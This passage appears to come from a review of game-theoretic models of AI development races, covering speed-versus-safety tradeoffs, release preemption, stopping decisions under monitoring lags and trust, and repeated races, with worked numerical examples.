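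The historical evidence on information is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap, but they picked the cases to illustrate the theory, so these can't show how often it holds. In one case, from the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded largely by rapidly building more missiles. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This supports the idea that secrecy can make a state race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. But the example gives no sign that the United States accepted a higher risk of accidents to build the missiles, which is the choice in the model.

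### Two options and a shared cost

In a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham and colleagues use a simpler model to ask when two equal countries would choose not to speed up AI development. They assume that one of the two will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, at which it puts less effort into reducing risk.

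The first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse or war. Each country still keeps its A or B after this loss, whereas a disaster in Armstrong's model cancels the prize.

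If a country accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace, its chance of being first rises by 0.5 − x. This gives it an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the cost and a coordination game if the cost is larger. The table uses invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, for which the gain is 1.6. Each payoff is that of the country named first.

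| Choices | c = 1 | c = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline against baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accelerated against baseline | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Baseline against accelerated | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Accelerated against accelerated | 5.0 | 3.0 |

A larger cost would end the prisoner's dilemma at c = 1. The countries could also end it by narrowing A − B, the difference between first and second place. With the other numbers unchanged, the game becomes a coordination game if either A − B falls below 5 or the slower country's chance of being first rises above 0.375.

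Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium however large c is. Once one country has accelerated, both lose c in full whatever the other does, so the other can improve its chances at no extra risk. This result depends on the assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. In the example, if a second country's acceleration reduced both countries' payoffs by more than a further 1.6, the best response to an accelerating rival would be to stay at the baseline pace. At c = 3, neither country would then accelerate.

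Returns earned before AGI arrives can also change the game. In a second version, the countries commit to a pace and collect a payoff in every round until one of them succeeds. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. At c = 1, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if a country earns at least 0.07 more per round by staying at the baseline pace than by accelerating alone. At c = 3, where restraint was already possible, it stops being an equilibrium if accelerating alone earns over 0.16 more per round. When AGI is a long way off, these interim payoffs matter more than the final prize and danger. So two developers could both believe that the last stage is too dangerous to rush, yet keep accelerating because the faster one earns more from its products in the meantime.

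## Theory: dividing resources between speed and safety

Chips and researchers that a developer assigns to safety can't also make its system more capable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this tradeoff in a race between firms to develop AGI. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". Moving resources to safety delays AGI in this model, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team's safety level affected who won but not when.

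The main result of this working paper is that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

### An example with two firms

The following example is a simplified version with its own formulas and invented numbers, but it behaves in the way that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. Each firm has a budget R and spends a share q of it on speed and the rest on safety. Its hazard rate, here its chance per year of reaching AGI, is Rq. The probability that its AGI causes a disaster is q, so a firm that spends everything on speed is certain to cause one. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a disaster costs each firm D, whoever causes it. If Firm B spends a share k on speed and both firms discount the future at rate r, Firm A's expected payoff is

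W = R[q(1 − q) − Dq² − Dk²] / (r + Rq + Rk).

Inside the brackets, q(1 − q) represents A's safe wins, Dq² the disasters A causes and Dk² the disasters B causes.

As in Lee and Wilde's research race, A does best where the benefit of slightly more speed, here after allowing for the extra danger, equals W, the value of still being in the race:

1 − 2(1 + D)q = W.

Two equal firms spend the same share of their budgets on speed. With D = 2, r = 0.1 and a budget of 0.5 each, the condition becomes 7q² + 0.2q − 0.2 = 0. Each firm then spends 15.5 percent of its budget on speed, and AGI has a 15.5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the same total budget of 1.

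| | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Average wait for AGI | Expected payoff of each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm, no rival | 10.8% | 9.2 years | 0.351 |
| Two firms maximising joint profit | 7.3% | 13.7 years | 0.134 |
| Two rivals | 15.5% | 6.4 years | 0.068 |
| Three rivals | 17.4% | 5.7 years | −0.047 |

Going from one firm to two adds 4.7 percentage points to the risk, and going from two to three adds another 1.9. The risk is lower under the joint plan than with a single firm, because the plan includes the harm a disaster would do to both firms, while only one can win the prize.

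One firm can improve matters a little by committing to more safety. An article on the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, says that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the example, if A commits to spending only 13 percent on speed, B's best response falls from 15.5 to 15.0 percent. A's payoff rises from 0.068 to 0.072, while B's rises to 0.101. Because B gains far more than A, each firm would prefer the other to commit first. If A cuts its share to 10 percent, it ends up slightly worse off than with no commitment.

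The firms in the example have identical preferences, but rivals may end up equally careless even if their preferences differ. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it to compete. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but leave the technology less powerful. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some care more about winning and others more about the danger. If that is right, a developer that worries more about the danger than its rival does would still build an equally risky system.

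### Racing towards an expected loss

Each of the three rivals in the table has a negative expected payoff, so each would be better off if nobody ever built AGI. But quitting while the other two carried on as before would lower a firm's expected payoff from −0.047 to −0.188, because it would still suffer from any disaster its rivals caused and would have no chance of the prize. UChicago Harris quotes Wioletta Dziuda giving the same reason why firms would stay in such a race. Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

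Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which the expected payoff turns negative the critical market size. In the example, a firm's payoff is zero when 2(1 + D)q = 1. With N equal firms, it is also zero when (1 + ND)q = 1, so the critical size is

N = 2 + 1/D.

With D = 2 the cutoff is 2.5, so two firms are below it and three are above. The cutoff stays above 2 however large D becomes, but this assumes that the risk of disaster rises in proportion to spending on speed. If the risk were q² instead of q, the cutoff at D = 2 would be 4. If it were the square root of q, so that even a little haste was very dangerous, the cutoff would be 1.75, and racing would leave even two firms with an expected loss. The theory therefore doesn't establish that a duopoly is below the cutoff.

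When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the risk of doom falls in races below the critical size and rises in races above it. Doubling each firm's budget in the example lowers the risk from 10.8 to 8.8 percent for one firm and from 15.5 to 15.1 percent for two, but raises it from 17.4 to 17.7 percent for three.

The reason is that a bigger budget changes W by bringing the end of the race closer, so firms discount its outcome less. Firms that expect to gain on average then value the race more and have less reason to take risks to end it quickly. For firms that expect to lose, the race becomes even worse, which gives each more reason to try to win it before a rival does.

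Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the example, supporting two firms achieves very little, since even unlimited budgets would leave the risk at 14.3 percent. With the same support, the risk from a single firm would fall towards zero, so almost all of the benefit would come from removing the rival.

### Three reasons to hurry

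Unlike these results, a working paper by Gan dated November 2026 separates a firm's reasons for hurrying into impatience, the contest for the prize, and the share of the risk that falls on others. Its model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent and customers get the rest, so a lab that slows down moves computing power to its customers, not to safety. Slowing down can still reduce the danger, because safety knowledge accumulates over time and a slower lab has more of it at each level of capability. But a slower lab also spends more months exposed to the danger at each level. The value of a month is the total net reduction in hazard over the whole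 takeoff period from one more month of delay.

A lab slows down until the value of a month falls to a level that Gan calls its hurdle. Suppose that N equal labs are racing and one speeds up by a month. Its system carries one Nth of the industry's danger, so the total hazard rises by only one Nth of the value of a month. In return, the lab receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth its discount rate r. It also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much an early arrival helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Setting the cost equal to the benefit and multiplying by N gives

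hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

When a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is only r. The rule reflects all of the danger, and since all labs arrive together, going faster doesn't improve any lab's chance of winning.

In the baseline, r is 0.25 percent a month. κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. The table shows the parts of each hurdle, in percent a month, and the outcome.

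| | Impatience | Risk to others | Contest | Hurdle | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 14.6 months | 81% |

With N = 1, the hurdle is also r, so a lab with no rival would take the same 69 months as labs under a common rule. Adding a second lab raises the chance of catastrophe by 47 percentage points, about twice as much as adding a third. Two racing labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, while three labs put in 50 percent.

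The contest is by far the largest part of the hurdle, but its share of the risk depends on the order in which the calculation removes the two causes, the contest and each lab's disregard for some of the danger it creates. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the risk with three labs falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each lab first has to count all of the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Gan averages the two orders and attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

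Both causes would disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab's systems, so each would take full account of the danger. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since real labs publish late and keep some of their work private.

### Does a third lab always make things worse?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold total resources fixed as they add firms, as if a regulator had broken up a large developer. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, but Gan assumes in the baseline that an industry of three labs is no more dangerous than an industry of two if all labs choose the same research share.

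Gan also tries the more natural assumption that each lab adds its own danger. The contest part of the hurdle then peaks at three labs, so a fourth lab can make each of the others slow down. The total risk still rises with every lab added, at least up to five. A third lab makes the first two hurry more under either assumption. With the same parameters, the formula has the third lab raising the hurdle from 7.5 to 8.3 percent a month under this assumption, compared with 5.0 to 8.3 under the earlier one.

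Two labs also respond to restraint differently than three do. If one lab slows down slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win, which affects how much that rival gains from further speed. In Gan's model, when all labs start at equal speeds, rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises to three times what each lab keeps anyway with three labs, and eight times with four.

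A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would, even if its rivals slow in response. In Gan's calculation, one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, the level a common rule would set. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve.

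### What the figures depend on

The 18 months for three racing labs and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and chooses κ to make that an equilibrium. This attributes to the contest any part of that choice that impatience and shared risk don't explain. The 69 months and the two-lab figures are results of the model, but they depend on the same inputs. Gan describes these figures as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the real danger.

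The conclusion about causes can change with the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the chance to about 4 percent, so racing is still much more dangerous than following the rule. But the contest then accounts for only 44 percent of the gap in risk on average, and the risk that falls on others accounts for more. A slower takeoff makes less difference. If three racing labs take 36 months, a common rule extends this to 84 months, with a 4 percent risk.

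The calibration fails when the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because no value of κ then makes labs choose a research share of 50 percent. In a very short takeoff, each month at a given level of capability is so dangerous that moving through it faster can reduce the total risk. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put half of their computing power into research does better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 percent, which is below the 11.8 percent threshold, although the surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff.

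The 69-month figure is also hard to use as a target, because it requires labs to stop nearly all capability research for years. If a common rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best one lowers the risk only to 47 percent, compared with 53 percent for two labs racing with no rule.

The fixed safety share also has a large effect. When Gan raises it from 5 to 25 percent for every lab, three racing labs increase their research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent. They can do this because the extra research takes computing power away from serving customers, whose payments don't count in the labs' payoffs. In the two-firm example, by contrast, a required minimum for safety spending would directly limit spending on speed. Safety rules that don't limit speed, such as the audits in the White House accord of September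 2026, would therefore work better if developers were already using all their spare computing power for research.

### When competition makes firms safer

Competition has the opposite effect in the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). One provider supplies a language model to at least two firms, which build competing products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider and the firms can all pay for extra safety training. Competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

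To see why, suppose that two firms, A and B, sell fairly similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) in a market of 1,000 consumers. Each unit costs a firm 0.4 to supply, including the cost of accidents, and the most that anyone would pay for a unit is 1. Tsoy's formula gives each firm a profit of 57.6, before any fixed fee to the provider. If safety training reduces A's cost to 0.37, A's profit rises to 65.5, while B's falls to 55.7 because A takes some of B's sales. A would therefore pay up to 7.9 for an improvement worth only 6.0 to the two firms together.

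Labs in Gan's model also compete to take business from a rival, but they do it by arriving earlier, while Tsoy's firms do it by having fewer accidents. The difference comes partly from who bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, an accident hurts only the firm whose product caused it, through a damaged reputation or a penalty, so safety gives a firm an advantage over its rivals, whereas a shared disaster hurts careful and careless firms equally.

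However, making the careless firm bear all of the harm isn't enough to reverse the effect. In the earlier example, suppose only the firm that caused a disaster loses D. Two rivals would then accept a risk of 13.8 percent, which is less than 15.5 percent but still more than the 10.8 percent a single firm would accept. They would still be competing for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first, and safety would still slow them down. In Tsoy's model, there is no prize for finishing first and extra safety training doesn't make a product less useful, so firms don't face this conflict.

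In Tsoy's model, customers don't pay more for a safer product, and safety affects a firm's sales only by lowering its costs. If buyers could recognise a safer system and were willing to pay more for it, firms would have another reason to invest in safety.

The result applies only partly to frontier developers. When they sell models to other businesses, they are in the position of Tsoy's provider. The provider may spend too little on safety, because the fees it negotiates don't fully pay it for the benefits. The main model has a single provider, so it can't show whether a second one would help. When developers sell chatbots directly to the public, they are closer to Tsoy's competing firms, and rivalry could well reduce everyday errors such as toxic replies or bad advice. But Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and a developer can't win customers from a rival by avoiding a disaster that would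 have ruined both.

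## Theory: deciding when to release and when to stop

A developer with a working system must decide when to release it. Longer testing makes the system safer, but a rival may release first. The developer must also decide whether to keep building more advanced systems or stop. Several recent models treat each decision as the choice of a date.

### How preemption works

Suppose two firms have equally good systems and are still testing them. If a firm releases after t years, its system is safe with probability 1 − e^(−0.5t), which is 39 percent after one year and 78 percent after three. The formula comes from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a draft paper about the race to AGI, and the numbers are invented.

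Releasing a system costs 2. The first firm to release gains 10 if its system is safe and loses 10 if it isn't, while the other firm gets nothing either way. If the chance of safety is s, releasing first has an expected payoff of 10s − 10(1 − s) − 2, or 20s − 12. Both firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

A firm with no rival would wait 5.4 years, by which time the system would have a 93 percent chance of being safe. At the start, this plan is worth 3.9.

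Suppose that A plans to release after 5.4 years. If B releases a day earlier, it gets almost all of the 3.9 instead of nothing. A can foresee this, so it would rather release a day before B, and B would then rather release a day before that. Each time, a firm gives up a little safety to be first. This stops at 22 months, when the system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and releasing it is worth nothing. Before then, a firm would do better to let its rival release first.

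This is called preemption. The firms rush to be first and use up everything they could have gained by waiting, so each expects a payoff of zero. Tan traces the argument to work from the 1980s, including a 1985 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole.

The result depends on both firms being ready to release at any time. If B couldn't release until the end of its third year, A could wait until just before then without the risk of B releasing first, and its system would have a 78 percent chance of being safe. In this model, two equal firms release earlier than a leader with a known head start would.

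### When firms wait for each other

In the example, neither firm learns anything from the other's release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), each firm can learn from what happens to its rival. Each of two equal firms can release in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing and then decide whether to release in the second. An unsafe system causes an accident as soon as it is released, and its owner then withdraws it. The accident costs the owner money but doesn't hurt the rival.

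If both firms are selling, they split the market, along with any losses. If both systems are safe, the firm that released earlier keeps the larger share. Tests catch some or all unsafe systems and never reject a safe one. The two systems may share flaws because AI developers use similar methods.

The table applies the paper's formulas to systems with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm with the whole market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 0.85 from an unsafe one, so releasing without testing loses money on average in the first period. Each payoff is one firm's total over both periods.

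| Risks of the two systems | Tests catch | Early firm's share | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while rival releases | Both release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 100% | 80% | 0.320 | 0.258 | 0.272 | 0.265 |
| Partly linked (correlation 0.5) | 100% | 80% | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.176 | 0.205 |
| Identical | 100% | 80% | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.080 | 0.145 |
| Identical | 85% | 55% | 0.129 | 0.110 | 0.180 | 0.145 |

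When the risks are unrelated, each firm does better to wait whatever its rival does. When the risks are partly linked, the firms are in a coordination game. Both may release early, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. When the risks are identical, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms release early and earn 0.145 each, though each would earn 0.200 if both waited.

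Similar technology has this effect because an early release benefits a firm mainly when both systems turn out to be safe. If the rival's system fails, a firm with a safe system gets the whole market in the second period even if it waited. The chance that both are safe is 16 percent when the risks are unrelated and 40 percent when they are identical. Two equal AI developers that use the same methods are closer to having identical risks.

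The last row shows the opposite problem. Here tests miss some unsafe systems, and a firm that releases early gains only a small advantage. Because the systems are identical, one firm's release shows both firms whether their systems are safe. Each would rather let the other take the risk of releasing early, so neither does, although each would earn more if both did.

A firm can learn from its rival only if the rival's experience is more informative than the firm's own tests. When the firm's own tests are more informative, Choi and colleagues find that a rival's early release makes the firm more eager to release too. They also find that, when profits and liability are equal and both periods have equal weight, the firms first race and then release early too rarely as the chance that a system is unsafe rises. When the risk is high enough, neither firm releases early, which also maximizes their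 joint profit.

The comparison so far is with the firms' joint profit. The public is also better off when nobody releases early, if an accident would do great harm to society and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first. Making firms pay more for accidents can align their joint interest with the public's. But each firm would still gain by releasing before its rival, so Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of releasing first or, where that is difficult, regulating releases directly.

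Waiting for the other firm to go first makes sense here under the assumption that a rival's accident doesn't harm the waiting firm. That assumption fails for AI disasters that would ruin both firms.

### When a disaster hits both firms

In Tan's model, both players lose the same amount in a disaster, whoever caused it. If we add this assumption to the first example, the first firm's payoff doesn't change, since it already lost 10 in a disaster, but the other firm now loses 10 too. The table shows each outcome's value at the date of release.

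| Release after | Chance that the system is safe | First firm | Other firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 months | 90% | 6 | −1 |
| 39 months | 80% | 4 | −2 |
| 22 months | 60% | 0 | −4 |
| 12 months | 40% | −4 | −6 |
| 5 months | 20% | −8 | −8 |

At 22 months, where preemption stopped before, a firm that lets its rival go first now expects to lose 4, so it would rather release slightly earlier itself. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date back to 5 months. At that point the system has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster and each firm expects to lose 8, so both would be better off if neither ever released.

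The firms would still release at 5 months if each firm's loss from a disaster were 20 instead of 10, because both columns of payoffs would fall by the same amount. If only the releasing firm bore the loss, raising it to 20 would delay the release until the system had a 73 percent chance of being safe.

Tan's own analysis fixes the chance of safety and derives how large the prize must be for a firm to release. Suppose that the system is 80 percent safe, releasing costs 2 and a disaster costs each side 10. A firm does better by releasing first than by letting its rival do so once the prize exceeds 2.5, but it expects a net gain only above 5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a firm there releases despite expecting a net loss. If a disaster costs each side 30, the region runs from 2.5 to 10. A planner who counted both sides' losses would release only if the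 prize exceeded 7.5 in the first case and 17.5 in the second.

However, comparing being first with being second assumes that somebody will release. At a prize of 4 in the first case, the first firm expects to lose 0.8 and the second to lose 2, but both get zero if neither releases. If the prize stayed at 4 forever, it would be an equilibrium for both to hold back, because neither firm would gain by releasing alone. If both expect the prize to grow past 5, they race again, because one of them would then release and each would want to move before the other.

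This explains much of the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, whose model allows mutual restraint if the disaster would be large enough. Tan says their model describes the period before a race starts, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which a player takes its rival's acceleration for granted. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only if a firm believes holding back won't prevent a release.

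The two systems must also be equally safe. Suppose a firm thinks its own system is 80 percent safe but its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10, the firm releases once the prize exceeds 1.25, instead of 2.5. If the loss would be 30, it would release even with no prize, just to keep its rival from going first. Fear of disaster then speeds up the race, and each firm may think its own system is the safer one. A firm that thought its rival's system was safer would hold back longer.

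Tan proposes either penalizing a firm for an unsafe release or giving the second firm a share of the prize. At a disaster cost of 10, the firms would wait for the planner's threshold of 7.5 if the penalty added 20 to the releasing firm's cost, or if the second firm received a third of the prize. Tan accepts that no company could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe in advance, so the penalty suits disasters that people would survive. Sharing the prize unequally works here only because releasing has a cost. If releasing were free, two equal firms would still race for any prize unless they split it evenly. Two exactly level teams behave in much the same way in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

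### How far two firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study the decision to stop developing a technology. Two equal firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and depends only on how advanced the leading system is. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built and face no further risk.

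Suppose the firms are level and A considers advancing for a short time dt while B stays where it is. Let g be the proportional rate at which advancing raises A's profit, and h the hazard rate of a disaster. Advancing raises A's future profits by a proportion g·dt, but carries a chance h·dt of losing them all. A should therefore advance if g is greater than h. The discount rate doesn't matter, because it applies equally to the profits gained and the profits lost.

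Two level firms go no further than the point at which g first falls to h. Suppose that both have reached it. If A stops, B sees this at once and prefers to stop too, because its rival has stopped. A can therefore end the danger by stopping. If A continued, it would take a risk that wasn't worth taking even against a stopped rival, and B might be advancing as well. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each can count on the others to stop after it.

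For the lower limit, Fudenberg and Koh calculate where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. They call this firm a monopolist. They assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from advancing, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

Both limits are easy to calculate in one of their examples. The value of the market to a firm grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as the firm's technology advances, and each firm's share depends on its lead. With the settings used here, g is 0.3 plus the share of the market the firm doesn't yet have. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40 percent a year, so after t years it is 0.2e^(0.4t). The table also includes a firm that has the whole market to itself.

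| Rival | Firm's share when it stops | g at that point | Stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0.30 | 1.0 years | 22% |
| One that never advances (lower limit) | 87% | 0.43 | 1.9 years | 44% |
| A level rival (upper limit) | 50% | 0.80 | 3.5 years | 78% |

Two firms that could agree on a common stopping point would choose 1.0 years, the same as a firm with no rival, because neither would gain market share from the other. Without an agreement, each expects to take customers from its rival, and this accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8 at the upper limit. In an equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate at these settings, both firms continue to that limit.

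The table also shows that the paper's "monopolist" still has a competitor. A true monopolist would stop almost a year earlier, so the gap between the two limits understates the effect of having a rival. The gap depends on how the firms compete. In another of the paper's examples, where better technology lowers production costs, the limits are much closer, at 0.51 and 0.59.

Greater danger restrains these firms, unlike those in Tan's model. Doubling the hazard rate at every point would lower the upper limit from 3.5 to 1.7 years, and quadrupling it would keep the firms from starting. The results differ because a firm here can expect its rival to stop in response, and because both have profits to protect once they stop.

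The restraint would disappear if advanced systems stayed dangerous after development ended. Fudenberg and Koh show that stopping would then only spare a firm further increases in the hazard rate, because it would face the existing danger either way. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10 percent, there would be no upper limit. A higher hazard rate at every point would also make firms race for longer, because they would have less to lose.

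### When a rival is slow to notice

In the model so far, each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh next add a random delay before the news arrives. The firm that stops first then falls behind, and the danger lasts until its rival finds out and stops too.

In the main example, advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, a rival's advance lowers it at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the hazard rate is constant at 1. Each firm would therefore prefer to stop immediately if the other did. With a discount rate of 10 percent, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times that profit, and stopping alone against a rival that never stops is worth 0.74 times.

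If news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, both firms racing forever is an equilibrium, and so is stopping together. If news arrives faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. The threshold is this high because stopping together is worth much more than racing, so a firm gains by stopping even if there is only a small chance that its rival will notice in time.

Each firm would still rather stop second, because once its rival stops, it can gain ground until it learns the news. Both may therefore hold out for a while, as in a war of attrition. The time they hold out is roughly proportional to the monitoring lag, because faster news leaves less to gain by stopping second.

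### When a firm doubts its rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop. In the last part of the model, each firm is rational with a known probability, which Fudenberg and Koh treat as a measure of trust. A firm that is not rational never stops. The firms can now coordinate in two ways.

One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. This is worthwhile if the rival is likely enough to be rational and to find out quickly. The sooner the rival learns of the stop, the less the first firm needs to trust it.

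Alternatively, both firms can agree to stop at a set time. Each is then tempted to continue until it sees that the other has stopped. Continuing keeps a firm from falling behind alone if its rival never stops, and if the rival is rational, the only downside is a period of extra danger. Faster news about the rival shortens that period, so firms need more trust to stop without checking.

The table converts the paper's thresholds into probabilities, using the numbers in the main example.

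| Average monitoring lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result when trust is 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% | Both firms race forever |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | One firm can stop first and the other follow |

With these figures and a lag of four years, two rational firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if trust is below 6.9 percent. Between 6.9 and 30.1 percent, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 30.1 percent, a firm is willing to stop first, which limits how likely the firms are to race forever.

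At a trust level of 8 percent, shortening the lag from four years to two makes cooperation impossible. Each firm now prefers to check before stopping, but news still arrives too slowly for either to risk stopping first. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation is possible again, but the paper's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still 97 percent. If trust were 20 percent, this bound would be 12 percent.

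The trust needed is low in this example because racing is so dangerous. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm facing a two-year lag would need 38 percent trust to stop first, instead of 17 percent. So these percentages are a poor guide to how much real AI developers would need to trust each other. More generally, better monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop together before the monitoring is fast enough to replace trust.

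Tan also warns that monitoring could backfire, for a different reason. A developer that sees its rival about to release may rush out its own unsafe system first. He doesn't derive this from his equations. His argument concerns the last stage of a race, whereas the problem in *Racing to Ruin* can arise as soon as the firms want to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit also depends on the assumption that firms stop permanently. If firms could resume, the threat of a renewed race could help them stop earlier, but it could also support equilibria in which they go further.

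## Theory: adjusting speed in response to the rival

A developer that slows down can usually speed up again, so each of two rivals can make its restraint depend on the other's. This can keep both at a cautious pace that neither would choose if it had to set its speed permanently. Whether it does depends largely on how much a developer gains by speeding up before its rival reacts.

### A race of many rounds

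*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019, preprint) models the AI race as a repeated game between two teams. Each team must complete W steps to finish, and in each round it develops either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c per round and advances the team by one step, while unsafe work avoids this cost and advances it by s steps. The teams divide market earnings of b per round in proportion to their speeds.

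The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it is unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2.

With c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one team is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe team earns 0.6. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* later used the same payoffs with human players.

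Han and colleagues compare teams that are always safe, teams that are always unsafe, and copiers, which start safe and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round. Two copiers both start safe and so stay safe, earning the same as two always-safe teams. The table uses the paper's formulas with a prize of 10,000 and a disaster probability of 55 percent. Each figure is a team's average payoff per round after allowing for disaster.

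| Team's strategy and its rival's | Race of 100 steps | Race of 1,000,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe against safe (or two copiers) | 51.0 | 1.005 |
| Unsafe against always safe | 68.6 | 1.087 |
| Unsafe against a copier | 68.4 | 0.907 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 34.7 | 0.903 |
| Always safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.600 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than what the teams earn along the way. An unsafe team beats a safe one and takes the whole prize, which outweighs a 55 percent chance of losing everything. Copying the rival barely helps, because the copier responds one round late, finishes just behind and gets none of the prize.

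In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the teams' regular earnings matter most. A team still does better by being unsafe against a rival that is always safe, because it takes most of the market in every round. Against a copier, the unsafe team has this advantage for only one round. After that both teams are unsafe, and the team that was unsafe first averages 0.907, when it could have had 1.005 by staying safe. With these numbers, two copiers can sustain safety only if the race has at least about 17,500 steps.

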